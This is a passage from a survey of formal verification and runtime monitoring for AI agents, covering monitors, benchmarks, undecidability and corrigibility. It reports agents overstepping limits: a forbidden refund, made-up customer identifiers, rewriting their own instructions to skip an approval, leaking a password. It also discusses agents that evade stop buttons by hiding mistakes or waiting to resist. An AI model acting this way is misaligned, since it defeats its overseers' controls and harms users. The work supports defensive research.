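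If AG ¬bad ("on every path, nothing bad ever happens") holds of such a graph, it holds whatever the language model chooses. EF del ("on some path, the record is eventually deleted") can hold of the graph even if the record is never deleted, because the language model may never choose that path.

### A monitor at work

A runtime monitor needs only the log. Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart defined three verdicts that a monitor can give on an LTL formula after reading a finite history:

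- **True**: the formula is true on every infinite continuation.
- **False**: it is true on none.
- **Undecided**: it is true on some continuations and false on others.

Take the formula G(del → Y(¬del S told)), "whenever the agent deletes a record, it had heard of an approval and had deleted nothing since". The monitor stores one bit, which starts at 0 and records whether the agent has an unused approval that it knows about. For each new log entry, the monitor does two things:

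1. If the entry contains del and the bit is 0, it gives the verdict "false", which is final.
2. It sets the bit to 1 if the entry contains told and to 0 if the entry contains del, and otherwise leaves it alone.

The table follows the monitor through the history s0 s1 s3 s5 s0 s1 s5, where the agent waits the first time but not the second.

| Point | Log entry | Bit before | Bit after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
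| 0 | idle | 0 | 0 | undecided |
| 1 | req, ok | 0 | 0 | undecided |
| 2 | ok, told | 0 | 1 | undecided |
| 3 | del | 1 | 0 | undecided |
| 4 | idle | 0 | 0 | undecided |
| 5 | req, ok | 0 | 0 | undecided |
| 6 | del | 0 | 0 | false |

The verdict never becomes "true", however long the agent behaves well, because the next deletion could still break the rule. The verdict on F del ("eventually the record is deleted"), by contrast, becomes "true" at the first deletion and can never be "false". No pure liveness requirement can receive the verdict "false", because by definition each finite history has some continuation that satisfies it.

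The monitor stays undecided forever on G(req → F(del ∨ ref)), "every request is eventually followed by a deletion or a refusal", because whatever has happened so far, the agent could still answer every request or never answer the next one. Monitoring this requirement is pointless unless it is given a deadline or the run ends.

In the table, the monitor gives the verdict "false" only after the record has been deleted. To prevent the deletion, the monitor has to intercept each tool call before it runs, add it to the log provisionally, and block it if the verdict would be "false". Barke and Murali give the example of an agent that looks up an order, checks the return policy and then tries to issue a refund. The monitor blocks the refund because its record shows that the customer has not yet sent the item back, and the agent asks for confirmation of the return instead.

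### Enforcing rules on tool calls

*AgentSpec* (2025) presents a language for rules of this kind. Each rule has a trigger, some conditions and a response. For example, if the agent is about to make a payment (the trigger) and the amount is above a limit (the condition), the program asks the user to confirm (the response).

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which is designed to enforce rules about the order of calls. Under one rule, a customer service agent may retrieve an order's details only if it has already looked up the customer by email, the lookup succeeded, and the order exists and belongs to that customer. Plain LTL would need a separate formula for every order and customer, whereas Agent-C's rules have variables that link the arguments of different calls.

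When the language model proposes a call, Agent-C proceeds as follows:

1. It checks that the arguments have the right types and reads any facts that the rules mention from the company's database.
2. It adds the call to the log and translates the log and the rules into first-order logic.
3. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas about numbers, strings and similar data can be true, checks the result.
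4. If the formula can be true, the call runs. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and has the language model generate another.
5. After a set number of failures, Agent-C gives up on the call and adds an error message to the language model's context.

If Agent-C has access to the probabilities of the language model's next words, it can go back to the start of the rejected call and continue from there. Companies that sell access to their models usually don't reveal these probabilities, so Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again.

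Agent-C treats rules about later actions differently. A rule such as "After opening a file, close it" stays undecided while the session lasts. When the language model tries to end the session, Agent-C adds an end marker to the log and runs the solver once more, much as LTLf evaluates a formula on a finished trace. If a file is still open, the session ends with an error, so Agent-C detects the violation but does not prevent it.

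Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers under written policies. "Conformance" is how often an agent follows the rules, and "utility" is how often it completes the task while following them.

| Model | Conformance without Agent-C | With Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
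| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The 100% follows from the design, since no call runs unless the solver accepts it, and its value depends on the quality of the rules and the database. The gain in utility is more informative, because blocking calls could easily have made the agents less useful. For the smaller open model Qwen3-32B, utility on the retail tasks rose from 25.52% to 53.31%. It reached 37.39% with *AgentSpec* and fell to 9.57% with DynaGuard, which uses a second language model as a judge.

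In one test, a customer who paid by credit card insisted on a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund despite instructions that forbade it. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a human.

### When blocked agents still fail

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) also used τ-bench but got much worse results. It tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three setups: without a verifier, with a verifier that looks for general mistakes, and with one that also has the policy rules. The table gives the share of tasks the agents completed without any violation.

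| Model and domain | No verifier | General verifier | Verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

The verifier intercepted up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely in most settings. They almost never succeeded safely without the verifier either, and adding it did little to help. Safe success was never lower with a verifier than without one, so the table doesn't support Dantas and colleagues' claim that enforcement reduces safe success.

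Most violations involved made-up identifiers. In one run without a verifier, a customer did not want to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345. The test system accepted the lookup, and the agent completed the task. Sah and colleagues report ungrounded identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs.

The verifier was the same language model with a different prompt, so the experiment provides little evidence about formal monitors. Sah and colleagues suggest a stricter check that rejects any identifier that no earlier tool call has returned. For a single identifier, this is the safety property G(use → Y O returned), which means that whenever the agent uses the identifier, a tool had already returned it. A monitor needs one bit of memory per identifier to enforce this property.

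Agent-C's rule about the owner of an order does something similar, which may partly explain its better results. But Kamath and colleagues also used stronger models and different rules, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

*OSGuard* (2026) tests computer-use agents on tasks with an added hazard. Over 45 runs, a guardrail lowered the share of unsafe completions from 37.8% to 33.3% but left the share of safe successes at 62.2%. It turned one unsafe run into a safe success and stopped another unsafe run, but it also stopped one run that had been going well.

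### Requirements with probabilities

An agent that samples its actions may occasionally break almost any rule. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson introduced, therefore replaces "on every path" and "on some path" with bounds on probability. The formula P≤p[γ] is true at a state if the probability that γ is true on a path from that state is at most p. The model is a Markov chain, a Kripke structure with a probability for each transition.

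Suppose the supervisor approves half of all requests and the agent fails to wait after one approval in ten. We add a copy of s5, labeled early, for deletions that come directly from s1. The formula P≤0.05[F≤2 early] means that the probability of an early deletion within two steps is at most 0.05. It is true at s0, because 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

Over 100 requests, however, the probability of at least one early deletion is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. With no limit on time, it is 1, because an agent that keeps working will eventually do anything that has a fixed chance of happening at each request. A useful probability bound therefore usually has to cover a limited period.

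The probabilities for an agent built on a language model have to be estimated, and *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this by counting how often each transition occurs. For a household robot, the designers choose a few conditions, such as "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen", and each combination of them is a state. In the paper's example, 184 steps started with the robot in the kitchen and the stove off. The robot turned the stove on in 31 of them, so this transition gets a probability of about 17%. While the robot works, a monitor computes the probability that it will stay safe and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold.

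The table gives the results for a simulated robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini, with a threshold of 0.9.

| Intervention | Unsafe behavior | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Add a warning to the prompt | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop the robot | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Dantas and colleagues cite the fall from 40.63% to 14.07% as a 65.37% reduction. The warnings evidently helped, but the probabilities behind them are rough. Wang and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 runs, and they calculated that estimating the probability of staying safe to within 0.1 with 95% confidence would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs.

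In driving simulations, which did not involve a language model, the monitor gave no false alarms at a threshold of 0.3. On average, it warned 15.84 seconds before the violation in the best scenario and 0.01 seconds before in the worst. At a threshold of 0.7, it warned much earlier in several scenarios but also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

### How many runs are enough?

If we only want to know how often an agent breaks a rule, we don't need a Markov chain. We can run the agent n times, let a monitor check each run, and report the share of violations. By Hoeffding's bound, the probability that this share differs from the true rate by ε or more is at most

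2e^(−2nε²)

To estimate the rate to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, we set ε = 0.01 and require the bound to be at most 0.05. This gives n ≥ ln(40)/0.0002 ≈ 18,444.4, so we need 18,445 runs. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many runs.

Showing that violations are rare takes far fewer runs if none occur. An agent with a violation rate of 1% or more has less than a 5% chance of completing 299 independent runs without a violation, because 0.99^299 ≈ 0.0495.

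Both calculations assume that the tests and real use draw on the same distribution of tasks. Suppose an agent breaks the rule in half of the requests that come with a misleading note, and never otherwise. If 2% of the test requests have such a note, the measured violation rate will be about 1%. If attackers attach notes to 20% of real requests, the actual rate will be 10%, and more runs on the old test set would not reveal this.

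### Checking household robots at three levels

Zhan and colleagues' SENTINEL, which tests household robots, uses sampled runs for branching-time formulas as well. It looks for errors at three levels:

- **Rules.** A language model translates safety rules from English into LTL, and a program checks whether each formula is equivalent to a reference formula.
- **Plans.** The model writes a high-level plan for a task in the simulator VirtualHome, and a program checks the plan against the LTL rules.
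- **Runs.** The model chooses actions in AI2-THOR, which simulates more of the physics. A program merges five runs of each task into a tree that branches where the runs diverge, and checks CTL formulas on the tree.

The last level can reveal dangers that a plan doesn't show, such as the robot putting a phone down where it could get wet.

| Model | Formulas equivalent to the reference | Plans safe and successful | Runs safe and successful |
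|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 86.9% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 87.7% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 84.6% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5% | 88.8% | 15.0% |

The four models wrote similarly good plans but differed greatly in how they carried out tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 translated rules less accurately than the two older models but completed far more runs safely. So among strong models, skill at translating rules predicts safe behavior poorly. Small models such as Llama 3.1 8B failed at both translation and planning.

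The share of safe runs can also mislead on its own, because an agent that gets little done has few chances to cause harm. Gemma 3 27B, which received camera images, had the highest share at 77.3%, but only 15.6% of its runs were both safe and successful.

Zhan and colleagues state that their method gives no formal guarantee. An unsafe state in the sampled tree shows that AG ¬unsafe is false of the agent in the simulator, but a tree without one doesn't prove the formula, because the sample may have missed an unsafe run. One run that halts proves EF halted, "on some path, the agent eventually halts", but no number of sampled runs that don't halt can refute it. A sampled tree can neither prove nor refute AG EF halted, because it may omit both states that the agent can reach and ways to halt it.

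Counterexamples can help an agent correct itself. Zhan and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.7 revise its actions up to three times, using either SENTINEL's counterexamples or comments from a language model judge. Safe success improved by 14.6% with the counterexamples and by 8.5% with the judge. The judge missed the problem in nearly 83% of the unsafe runs. In one case, it repeatedly overlooked a metal spoon in a microwave that the robot was about to turn on. Checking the formula G ¬(on ∧ metal), "the microwave is never on with metal inside", revealed the problem.

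### From English to formulas

Every method so far depends on someone writing the right formula. If a language model translates the rules into formulas, its mistakes are hard to notice, because a wrong formula usually looks as well-formed as a right one. In SENTINEL's tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made no syntax errors, but about a quarter of their formulas had the wrong meaning.

Dantas and colleagues give much lower figures for translation, from 24.8% to 34.2% correct. These come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), in which language models translated descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a language for stating a starting situation and a goal. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were syntactically valid and 94.4% described a problem that a planning program could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The best model with additional training,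 Gemma 2 27B, reached 34.2%.

These figures are weak evidence of how well current models translate safety rules. The tested models date from 2024, the problems involved only stacking blocks, moving balls and painting floor tiles, and PDDL goals are not temporal formulas. Many errors also did not come from misunderstanding the text. The models often declared types for objects in domains that don't use types, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake. SENTINEL's results are more recent and concern LTL, but its reference formulas come from templates, and real policies may be harder to translate.

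Testing a translated formula on example logs can expose errors if the examples are well chosen. Suppose a model translates "each deletion needs its own approval, which the agent has heard about" as G(del → O told), which means "whenever the agent deletes a record, it has been told of an approval at some point up to now". This formula lets the approval for one deletion cover later ones too, but testing it on a log with only one deletion won't expose the mistake.

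### Which logics do people use?

Temporal logic is the most common formal basis in the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, with 13 using it. Only one study, *ProbGuard*, relies on probabilistic methods.

They also rated the evidence for nine main claims with GRADE, a system from medicine. Seven received the lowest rating, "very low", meaning the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. These seven include the claims about PDDL translation, *ProbGuard*'s early warnings, full conformance through runtime enforcement, and the verifier tax. The other two claims, rated "moderate", are that over 90% of the LTL formulas that language models write are syntactically correct and that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark.

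The selection of studies is also incomplete. When Dantas and colleagues repeated their search in September 2026, it returned only 13 of the 38 studies, plus ten eligible studies that the first search had missed.

Barke and Murali list 21 example requirements, name a suitable logic for each, and mark the ten they found in related work on agent reliability. The table shows a selection.

| Logic | Example requirement | Found in related work? |
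|---|---|---|
| LTL | The agent never uses a permission after someone revokes it | yes |
| Trace logic with counting | Spending on tool calls stays within the budget | yes |
| PCTL | The probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most ε | yes |
| HyperLTL | The output does not depend on content marked as untrustworthy | no, but a natural extension |
| Timed logic | The agent produces a result within n seconds | no, but a natural extension |
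| Dynamic epistemic logic | The agent gives up a belief after seeing evidence against it | no, speculative |
| Epistemic logic for several agents | Cooperating agents have mutual knowledge of their plan | no, speculative |

Related work includes all three requirements that need only LTL, but none of the three about knowledge or belief. The list has no examples from ATL or hybrid logic. It is illustrative, not a count of publications, but the pattern makes sense. A monitor can check many LTL requirements on a single log, whereas K_a requires a model of every history that looks the same to the agent, and B_a requires a way to measure what a language model believes.

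Some requirements about belief have a version that can be checked from the log alone. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) introduces SafeActBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents establish the necessary facts before they take consequential actions. For each action and each fact it depends on, the requirement has the form G(act → Y O established), "whenever the agent takes the action, it established the fact at some earlier point". A program checks this from the task, the tool calls and their effects, without reading the model's reasoning or using another model as a judge. The best of ten combinations of model and supporting software, Claude-5 in Claude Code, handled 67.2% of cases correctly. The same model scored 63.4% with different supporting software, so the result depends partly on that software.

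## Which safety requirements escape these logics?

Some requirements can be expressed in one logic but not another. For example, LTL cannot express the requirement that a check happen at every second step, but the mu-calculus can. Changing the logic doesn't help when no algorithm can decide the requirement for every agent, when nobody can reliably test whether its atomic propositions are true, or when the model misdescribes the agent. Other requirements concern an agent's reasons, or how much of one good to give up for another.

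### No algorithm for every program

Model checking algorithms take a finite graph as input. If an agent may be any program with unlimited memory, checking the same requirements can be undecidable. Suppose the records agent has no gate, and let Q be any program. We can build an agent that runs Q and, if Q halts, deletes a record without approval. The formula G(del → Y ok) means that whenever the agent deletes a record, an unused approval existed at the previous step. This agent violates the formula if and only if Q halts, so an algorithm that could check the formula for every agent would solve the halting problem.

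Henry Rice proved in 1953 that a property of what programs compute is undecidable unless all programs have it or none do. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives "This agent stays within its refund limit" as an example of an undecidable property.

Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that correctly decides, for every program, whether it stays within its refund limit, but someone can still prove that a particular agent does. If the agent's code contains no instruction that pays refunds, the proof takes one line. A designer can also enforce the limit on any agent by routing all refunds through a small program that adds them up and refuses any that would exceed the limit. *Intent-Driven Computing* objects that runtime monitors detect effects only after the damage may be done, but this program checks each refund before it is paid.

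*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this design. A judge function checks each output of the AI system, and if it rejects one, the system returns a fixed output that the judge accepts. The result is aligned by construction, as far as the judge is right, but the AI has to halt before the judge can check its output. A language model that runs in a loop may never halt, so the paper proposes a step counter that forces the model into a final state.

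According to the preprint, halting makes alignment decidable but does not make an agent aligned, although the journal version has a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). Halting also isn't necessary for decidability. The records agent runs forever, but an algorithm can still decide every LTL formula about it because the agent has only six states.

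Real computers also have finite memory, so in principle everything about them is decidable, but one megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, far too many to check. A time limit helps more. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies neural networks only four units wide that repeatedly take their own output as input. Without a limit on the number of rounds, even approximating their worst possible output is undecidable. With a limit of T rounds, the problem is NP-hard if the input size grows with T itself, and NEXP-hard if T is written in binary, so that 20 digits stand for about a million rounds. NEXP is the exponential-time counterpart of NP.

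*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) finds a similar divide for agents that an attacker may have altered. Whether such an agent will stay safe forever is undecidable in general. A randomized algorithm can check in polynomial time whether it stays safe for a fixed number of steps, but this doesn't rule out unsafe behavior after that.

Several recent papers draw broader conclusions about alignment from such theorems. Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, proves that no procedure can certify only aligned systems, cover every possible input and run in polynomial time. An engineer can achieve any two of these together but must give up the third, for example by testing every input and giving up polynomial running time.

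Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites Agarwal's results and the PSPACE-completeness of LTL model checking as reasons why alignment is not solvable, but grants that worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify. The LTL result is weak support because LTL model-checking time grows only linearly with the size of the model. His argument is stronger for agents that must behave well in conditions nobody has listed.

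*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* goes further and argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. The theorems show that some questions about such a system have no general method of solution, but other questions can be easy. For example, if every deletion goes through the gate, a computer that can run any program still cannot delete a record without approval.

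### Atoms that nobody can test reliably

A model checker takes the labels as given. Looking in the database is an exact test for del. A person or a language model has to judge whether "harm" or "deceived" applies, and definitions of deception depend on what the listener believes, which is even harder to observe.

Barke and Murali give "busy intersection" and "rotten food" as examples of atoms that a learned model might evaluate. What counts as busy differs between rush hour and 2 a.m., and between a large city and a small town. The model's judgments must also be consistent with one another. If it labels the same meal both "rotten" and "safe to eat", the trace describes an impossible meal. Barke and Murali know of no well-founded way to record which judgments exclude or imply one another.

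Errors accumulate over a run. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of steps, independently. The probability of at least one error in 100 steps is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If a judge labels each step of a run and is wrong about 1% of steps, independently, the chance of at least one error in 100 steps is 63%. Keeping that chance below 5% requires an error rate of at most about 0.05% per step. The effect of an error depends on the formula. For G ¬harm, "the agent never causes harm", a single false alarm fails a harmless run, so 63% of harmless 100-step runs fail. For F satisfied, "eventually the user is satisfied", a single false positive passes a run, so 63% of the 100-step runs in which the user is never satisfied pass.

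Taking the majority of three independent judges lowers the error rate per step to about 0.03% and the chance of an error in 100 steps to about 3%. But three copies of one language model aren't independent, since they will often misjudge the same texts.

Adding more judges can't help if the deciding fact doesn't exist yet. In an example from Großmann, an AI system helps a pharmaceutical company optimize a protein interaction, and later a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction. Whether the help was harmful then depends on a later event that nobody could have found in the history at the time. He argues for judging an action by standards fixed in advance, as negligence law does. The atom "harm was foreseeable" would depend only on the history so far, though somebody would still have to decide what was foreseeable.

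### Models that leave something out

Exact atoms don't help if the trace misrepresents the run. In the earlier example of an agent that hands a file to a sub-agent, whether the run violated the rule against acquiring a file twice depended on where the log placed the first agent's release. The release could reasonably be placed either when the first agent stopped using the file or when the whole task was finished with it. Barke and Murali conclude that the mapping from runs to logs needs a careful definition of its own. A specification about resources should therefore define when a resource counts as released.

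Their second example is an agent that may answer an email only if the sender's address accepts replies. The agent reads an email, leaks a password and then sends a permitted answer. This behavior satisfies the rule because no atom represents leaking a password.

Barke and Murali suggest reversing the default, so that the agent may do only what is listed. This could be written as G(read ∨ reply ∨ idle), "at every step, the agent reads an email, replies or is idle". The formula catches the leak if the logger records it as an action not on the list. It misses a password hidden in the wording of a permitted reply, and anything the agent sends through a channel the logger doesn't cover.

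It is hard to list everything in advance for today's agents. Foster describes them as working in open environments, without a complete model of which observations matter or what each action will do.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

Even a correct model can go out of date. Barke and Murali point out that an agent may revise its own memory, instructions or code while it runs. Suppose an engineer checks the careful records agent, which deletes only after it has heard of the approval. If the agent later edits its instructions to stop waiting and save time, this adds the transition s1→s5, and the engineer's result, though correct when it was obtained, no longer applies to the agent.

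If an agent's memory is finite and we know how its contents affect behavior, we can include it in the model's states. We can also use LAMB to state what would hold after a particular update, but only if someone has listed the possible updates.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that this problem has no general solution. He agrees with Melo and colleagues that an algorithm can check one fixed finite system, but shows that no algorithm can decide whether a property holds for all possible finite systems, any of which a self-modifying agent might become.

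He then treats self-modification as a rule that turns each program into a successor. For certain rules, he proves that no algorithm can decide whether a program and its successor have the same safety status (both safe or both unsafe). He concludes from this that even if we know the current program is safe, no algorithm can decide whether its successor is. Only a system that has stopped changing what it computes could then have a lasting safety certificate.

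The paper's example shows that this conclusion doesn't follow. In the example, "safe" means that a program answers on every input, and the rule turns each program into one that answers on at most one input. Every successor is therefore unsafe, including the successor of a safe program. The only undecidable question is whether the current program is safe.

Other rules make the successor's safety undecidable even when the current program is known to be safe, for example if the successor is safe only when some program inside the current agent halts. But designers can often restrict the rule. If the agent can rewrite everything except the gate, G(del → Y ok) holds after every modification, even if the agent keeps changing what it computes. Gumbau Mezquita counts such containment as a sacrifice of generality. Strictly it is one, because the agent can no longer change the gate, but it can still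 run any program behind it.

The gate also answers his argument that anything capable of auditing a general AI must itself be a general AI, which then needs its own auditor, and so on without end. This may be true of a supervisor that has to predict everything the agent will do, but the gate only has to check one fact before one kind of action. Its protection is also narrow, since it has no effect on anything that doesn't pass through it.

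### What rewards express and formulas don't

In reinforcement learning, designers state what they want as a reward function, which assigns a number to each transition. The agent learns to maximize the expected total, usually with later rewards counting for less.

Rewards can express trade-offs. An LTL formula is either true or false of a path, so G(del → Y told), "whenever the agent deletes a record, an approval had reached it at the previous step", treats one early deletion and a thousand as equally bad. Suppose a reward function gives a penalty of 1 for waiting one step and 20 for attempting a deletion without approval. If an approval exists with probability p, the expected penalty for not waiting is 20(1 − p), which is less than 1 if p is above 0.95. The two penalties determine this threshold, whereas someone has to choose the threshold in a formula with a probability bound.

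Formulas express guarantees better than rewards do. Suppose the reward for the first deletion of a record is 1, and shrinks by 10% for every step that passes. A plan that is certain to delete the record at step 3 has an expected reward of 0.9^3 = 0.729. A plan that deletes it at step 1 with probability 85%, and otherwise never does, has an expected reward of 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765. The second plan has the higher expected reward, but only the first guarantees F del, "eventually the record is deleted". Slower discounting corrects this case, but the problem returns if the certain deletion comes late enough.

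In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2023), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved that reward functions that produce a single number from the current transition cannot express most multi-objective, risk-sensitive or modal tasks.

A small example shows the difficulty with several objectives. Suppose an agent can answer 100 requests a day from two departments, and we want the department that gets fewer answers to get as many as possible. If the reward adds a fixed amount for each answer and one department's answers add more, the agent does best by serving only that department. If both departments' answers add the same amount, every division of the 100 answers gives the same total. No choice of amounts makes the agent prefer 50 answers each.

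Modal tasks, such as AG EF idle ("from every reachable state, the agent can reach an idle state"), concern what is possible. A reward function scores the transitions the agent takes, but this requirement depends on which other transitions it could have taken. An engineer who knows the transition graph can find the states from which idle is unreachable and penalize entering them. But this requires solving the model checking problem first, and again whenever the graph changes.

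Rohan Subramani and colleagues extended the comparison to 17 ways of stating objectives in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They found that LTL and several richer kinds of reward can each express some task that the others can't, and that no formalism is both the most expressive and easy to optimize with current techniques.

### Are corrigibility and honesty conditions on histories?

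*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) defines a corrigible agent as one that does not resist when authorized people try to change its goals or constraints. Part of this requirement is easy to write down. For the agent with a stop button, that part includes G(press → X halted), which means "whenever the operator presses the button, the agent is halted at the next step".

An agent can satisfy this formula by ensuring that nobody presses the button, for instance by hiding its mistakes. The formula AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F halted ("at every reachable state, the operator can ensure that the agent is eventually halted") doesn't prevent this either, since the misled operator could still press the button. To rule out such manipulation, we have to compare the run with others in which the agent did not influence the operator. Somebody must then decide which influence is acceptable, because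 an agent also influences the operator when it truthfully explains that stopping now would corrupt a database.

Holtman adds a safety layer to an agent that maximizes a utility function, removing the agent's incentive to resist changes. His proof that this works covers a large set of model universes, but not hostile ones, which may contain forces strong enough to break the layer.

One might also want an agent to accept correction for the right reasons. Suppose one agent halts because it accepts the operator's authority, and another halts because it is waiting for a chance to resist successfully. If the model includes such a chance, the agents' paths differ and a formula can distinguish them. Otherwise, they have the same model and satisfy the same formulas in every logic discussed here. A requirement about motives is therefore largely a requirement to model more situations, including ones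 that no test has produced.

The rule against lying, "the agent never says p while believing that p is false", is a condition on histories only if there is a test of belief, and there is no agreed test for language models. We could instead require that the agent say p only if its logged observations support p, which a monitor can check. However, an agent that says p while believing it is false would meet this requirement if its log contained misleading evidence for p, even though by most definitions it would be lying.

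The user's intentions are no easier to define. Großmann notes that "intention" can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Unless someone specifies which meaning applies before the agent acts, almost any bad result can later be called unintended.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose giving AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee requires a world model of how the system affects its environment, a safety specification, and a verifier to establish that the system meets the specification in the world model. Model checking has the same three parts, with a Kripke structure or Markov chain as the world model and a formula as the specification.

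The proposal's model of the world needs to cover only the effects that matter to the specification, but it should, where feasible, allow more behavior than can really occur. Whether this is safe depends on the formula. As with graphs built by hand, if AG ¬bad, "on every path, nothing bad ever happens", holds in the model, it holds in the real system. But an extra transition can make AG EF halted, "from every reachable state, the agent can reach a halted state", true in the model when the real agent can't be stopped. With strategies, extra moves are a cautious assumption for the agent but not for the operator.

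Critics doubt that anyone can build good enough world models. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs need fully specified rules, which biology and chemistry don't have, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research area but says that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct". Großmann adds that systems that are safe individually can still cause harm together, so guaranteeing each one's safety would not be enough.

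Experts disagree about whether this research is worthwhile. In *Expert Survey* (2025), they rated the importance and tractability of many research areas. "Building verifiable and robust AI architectures" had the highest combined variance, at 2.80, compared with 0.47 for overseeing and monitoring agents built on language models. Only about a dozen people rated each of these areas, so the figures are rough.

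A more recent reply is that agents could learn the missing models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent refine a predictive model as it works and also build a simplified version that a verifier can analyze. It cites methods for measuring the error that the simplification introduces. Measuring this error helps, but the error can grow quickly. If the model's predictions are off by 1% at each step, its probability for an event within 100 steps could be off by up to 63 percentage points. The measurement also comes from situations the agent has already met, while a safety guarantee is most useful in new ones.

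### Proofs get cheaper

One practical objection to formal guarantees, that proofs take experts years to write, is now much weaker. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected language models to shorten this work. It doesn't matter if a model makes up nonsense, because the proof checker, a small program, rejects every invalid proof and the model can try again.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

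According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of the test programs that call these libraries and show that each exits without a crash, memory error or failed assertion on every input under 64 MB. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so no amount of testing could show this.

The result is an advance, and the requirement suits formal proof unusually well because there is an exact test for a crash, the code doesn't change while it runs, and the world model describes a RISC-V processor and parts of Linux. But a library can meet the specification if it decompresses a file into the wrong text without crashing, and the proofs don't apply to other kinds of processor.

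Others are already working on that last limit. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program on x86 processors, which are more widely used than RISC-V and harder to model. The proof is about the finished machine code, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

Specifications have not become easier to get right at the same pace. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that AI has made formal verification mainstream but warns that verified systems can still have bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but Dantas and colleagues also call specification the bottleneck for agents.

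Tolmach and Klaus discuss a case closer to AI agents. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and got 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing errors. Tolmach and Klaus think this was a good way to find bugs but isn't evidence that the code is correct. The formalization also covers the ordinary program around the language model, not the model's choices.

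For the records agent, the ordinary program includes the gate. A proof about the gate's code could establish G(del → Y ok) whichever language model chooses the agent's moves. The proof would still assume that ok is true only when the supervisor has approved the deletion, and that the agent can reach the database only through the gate.
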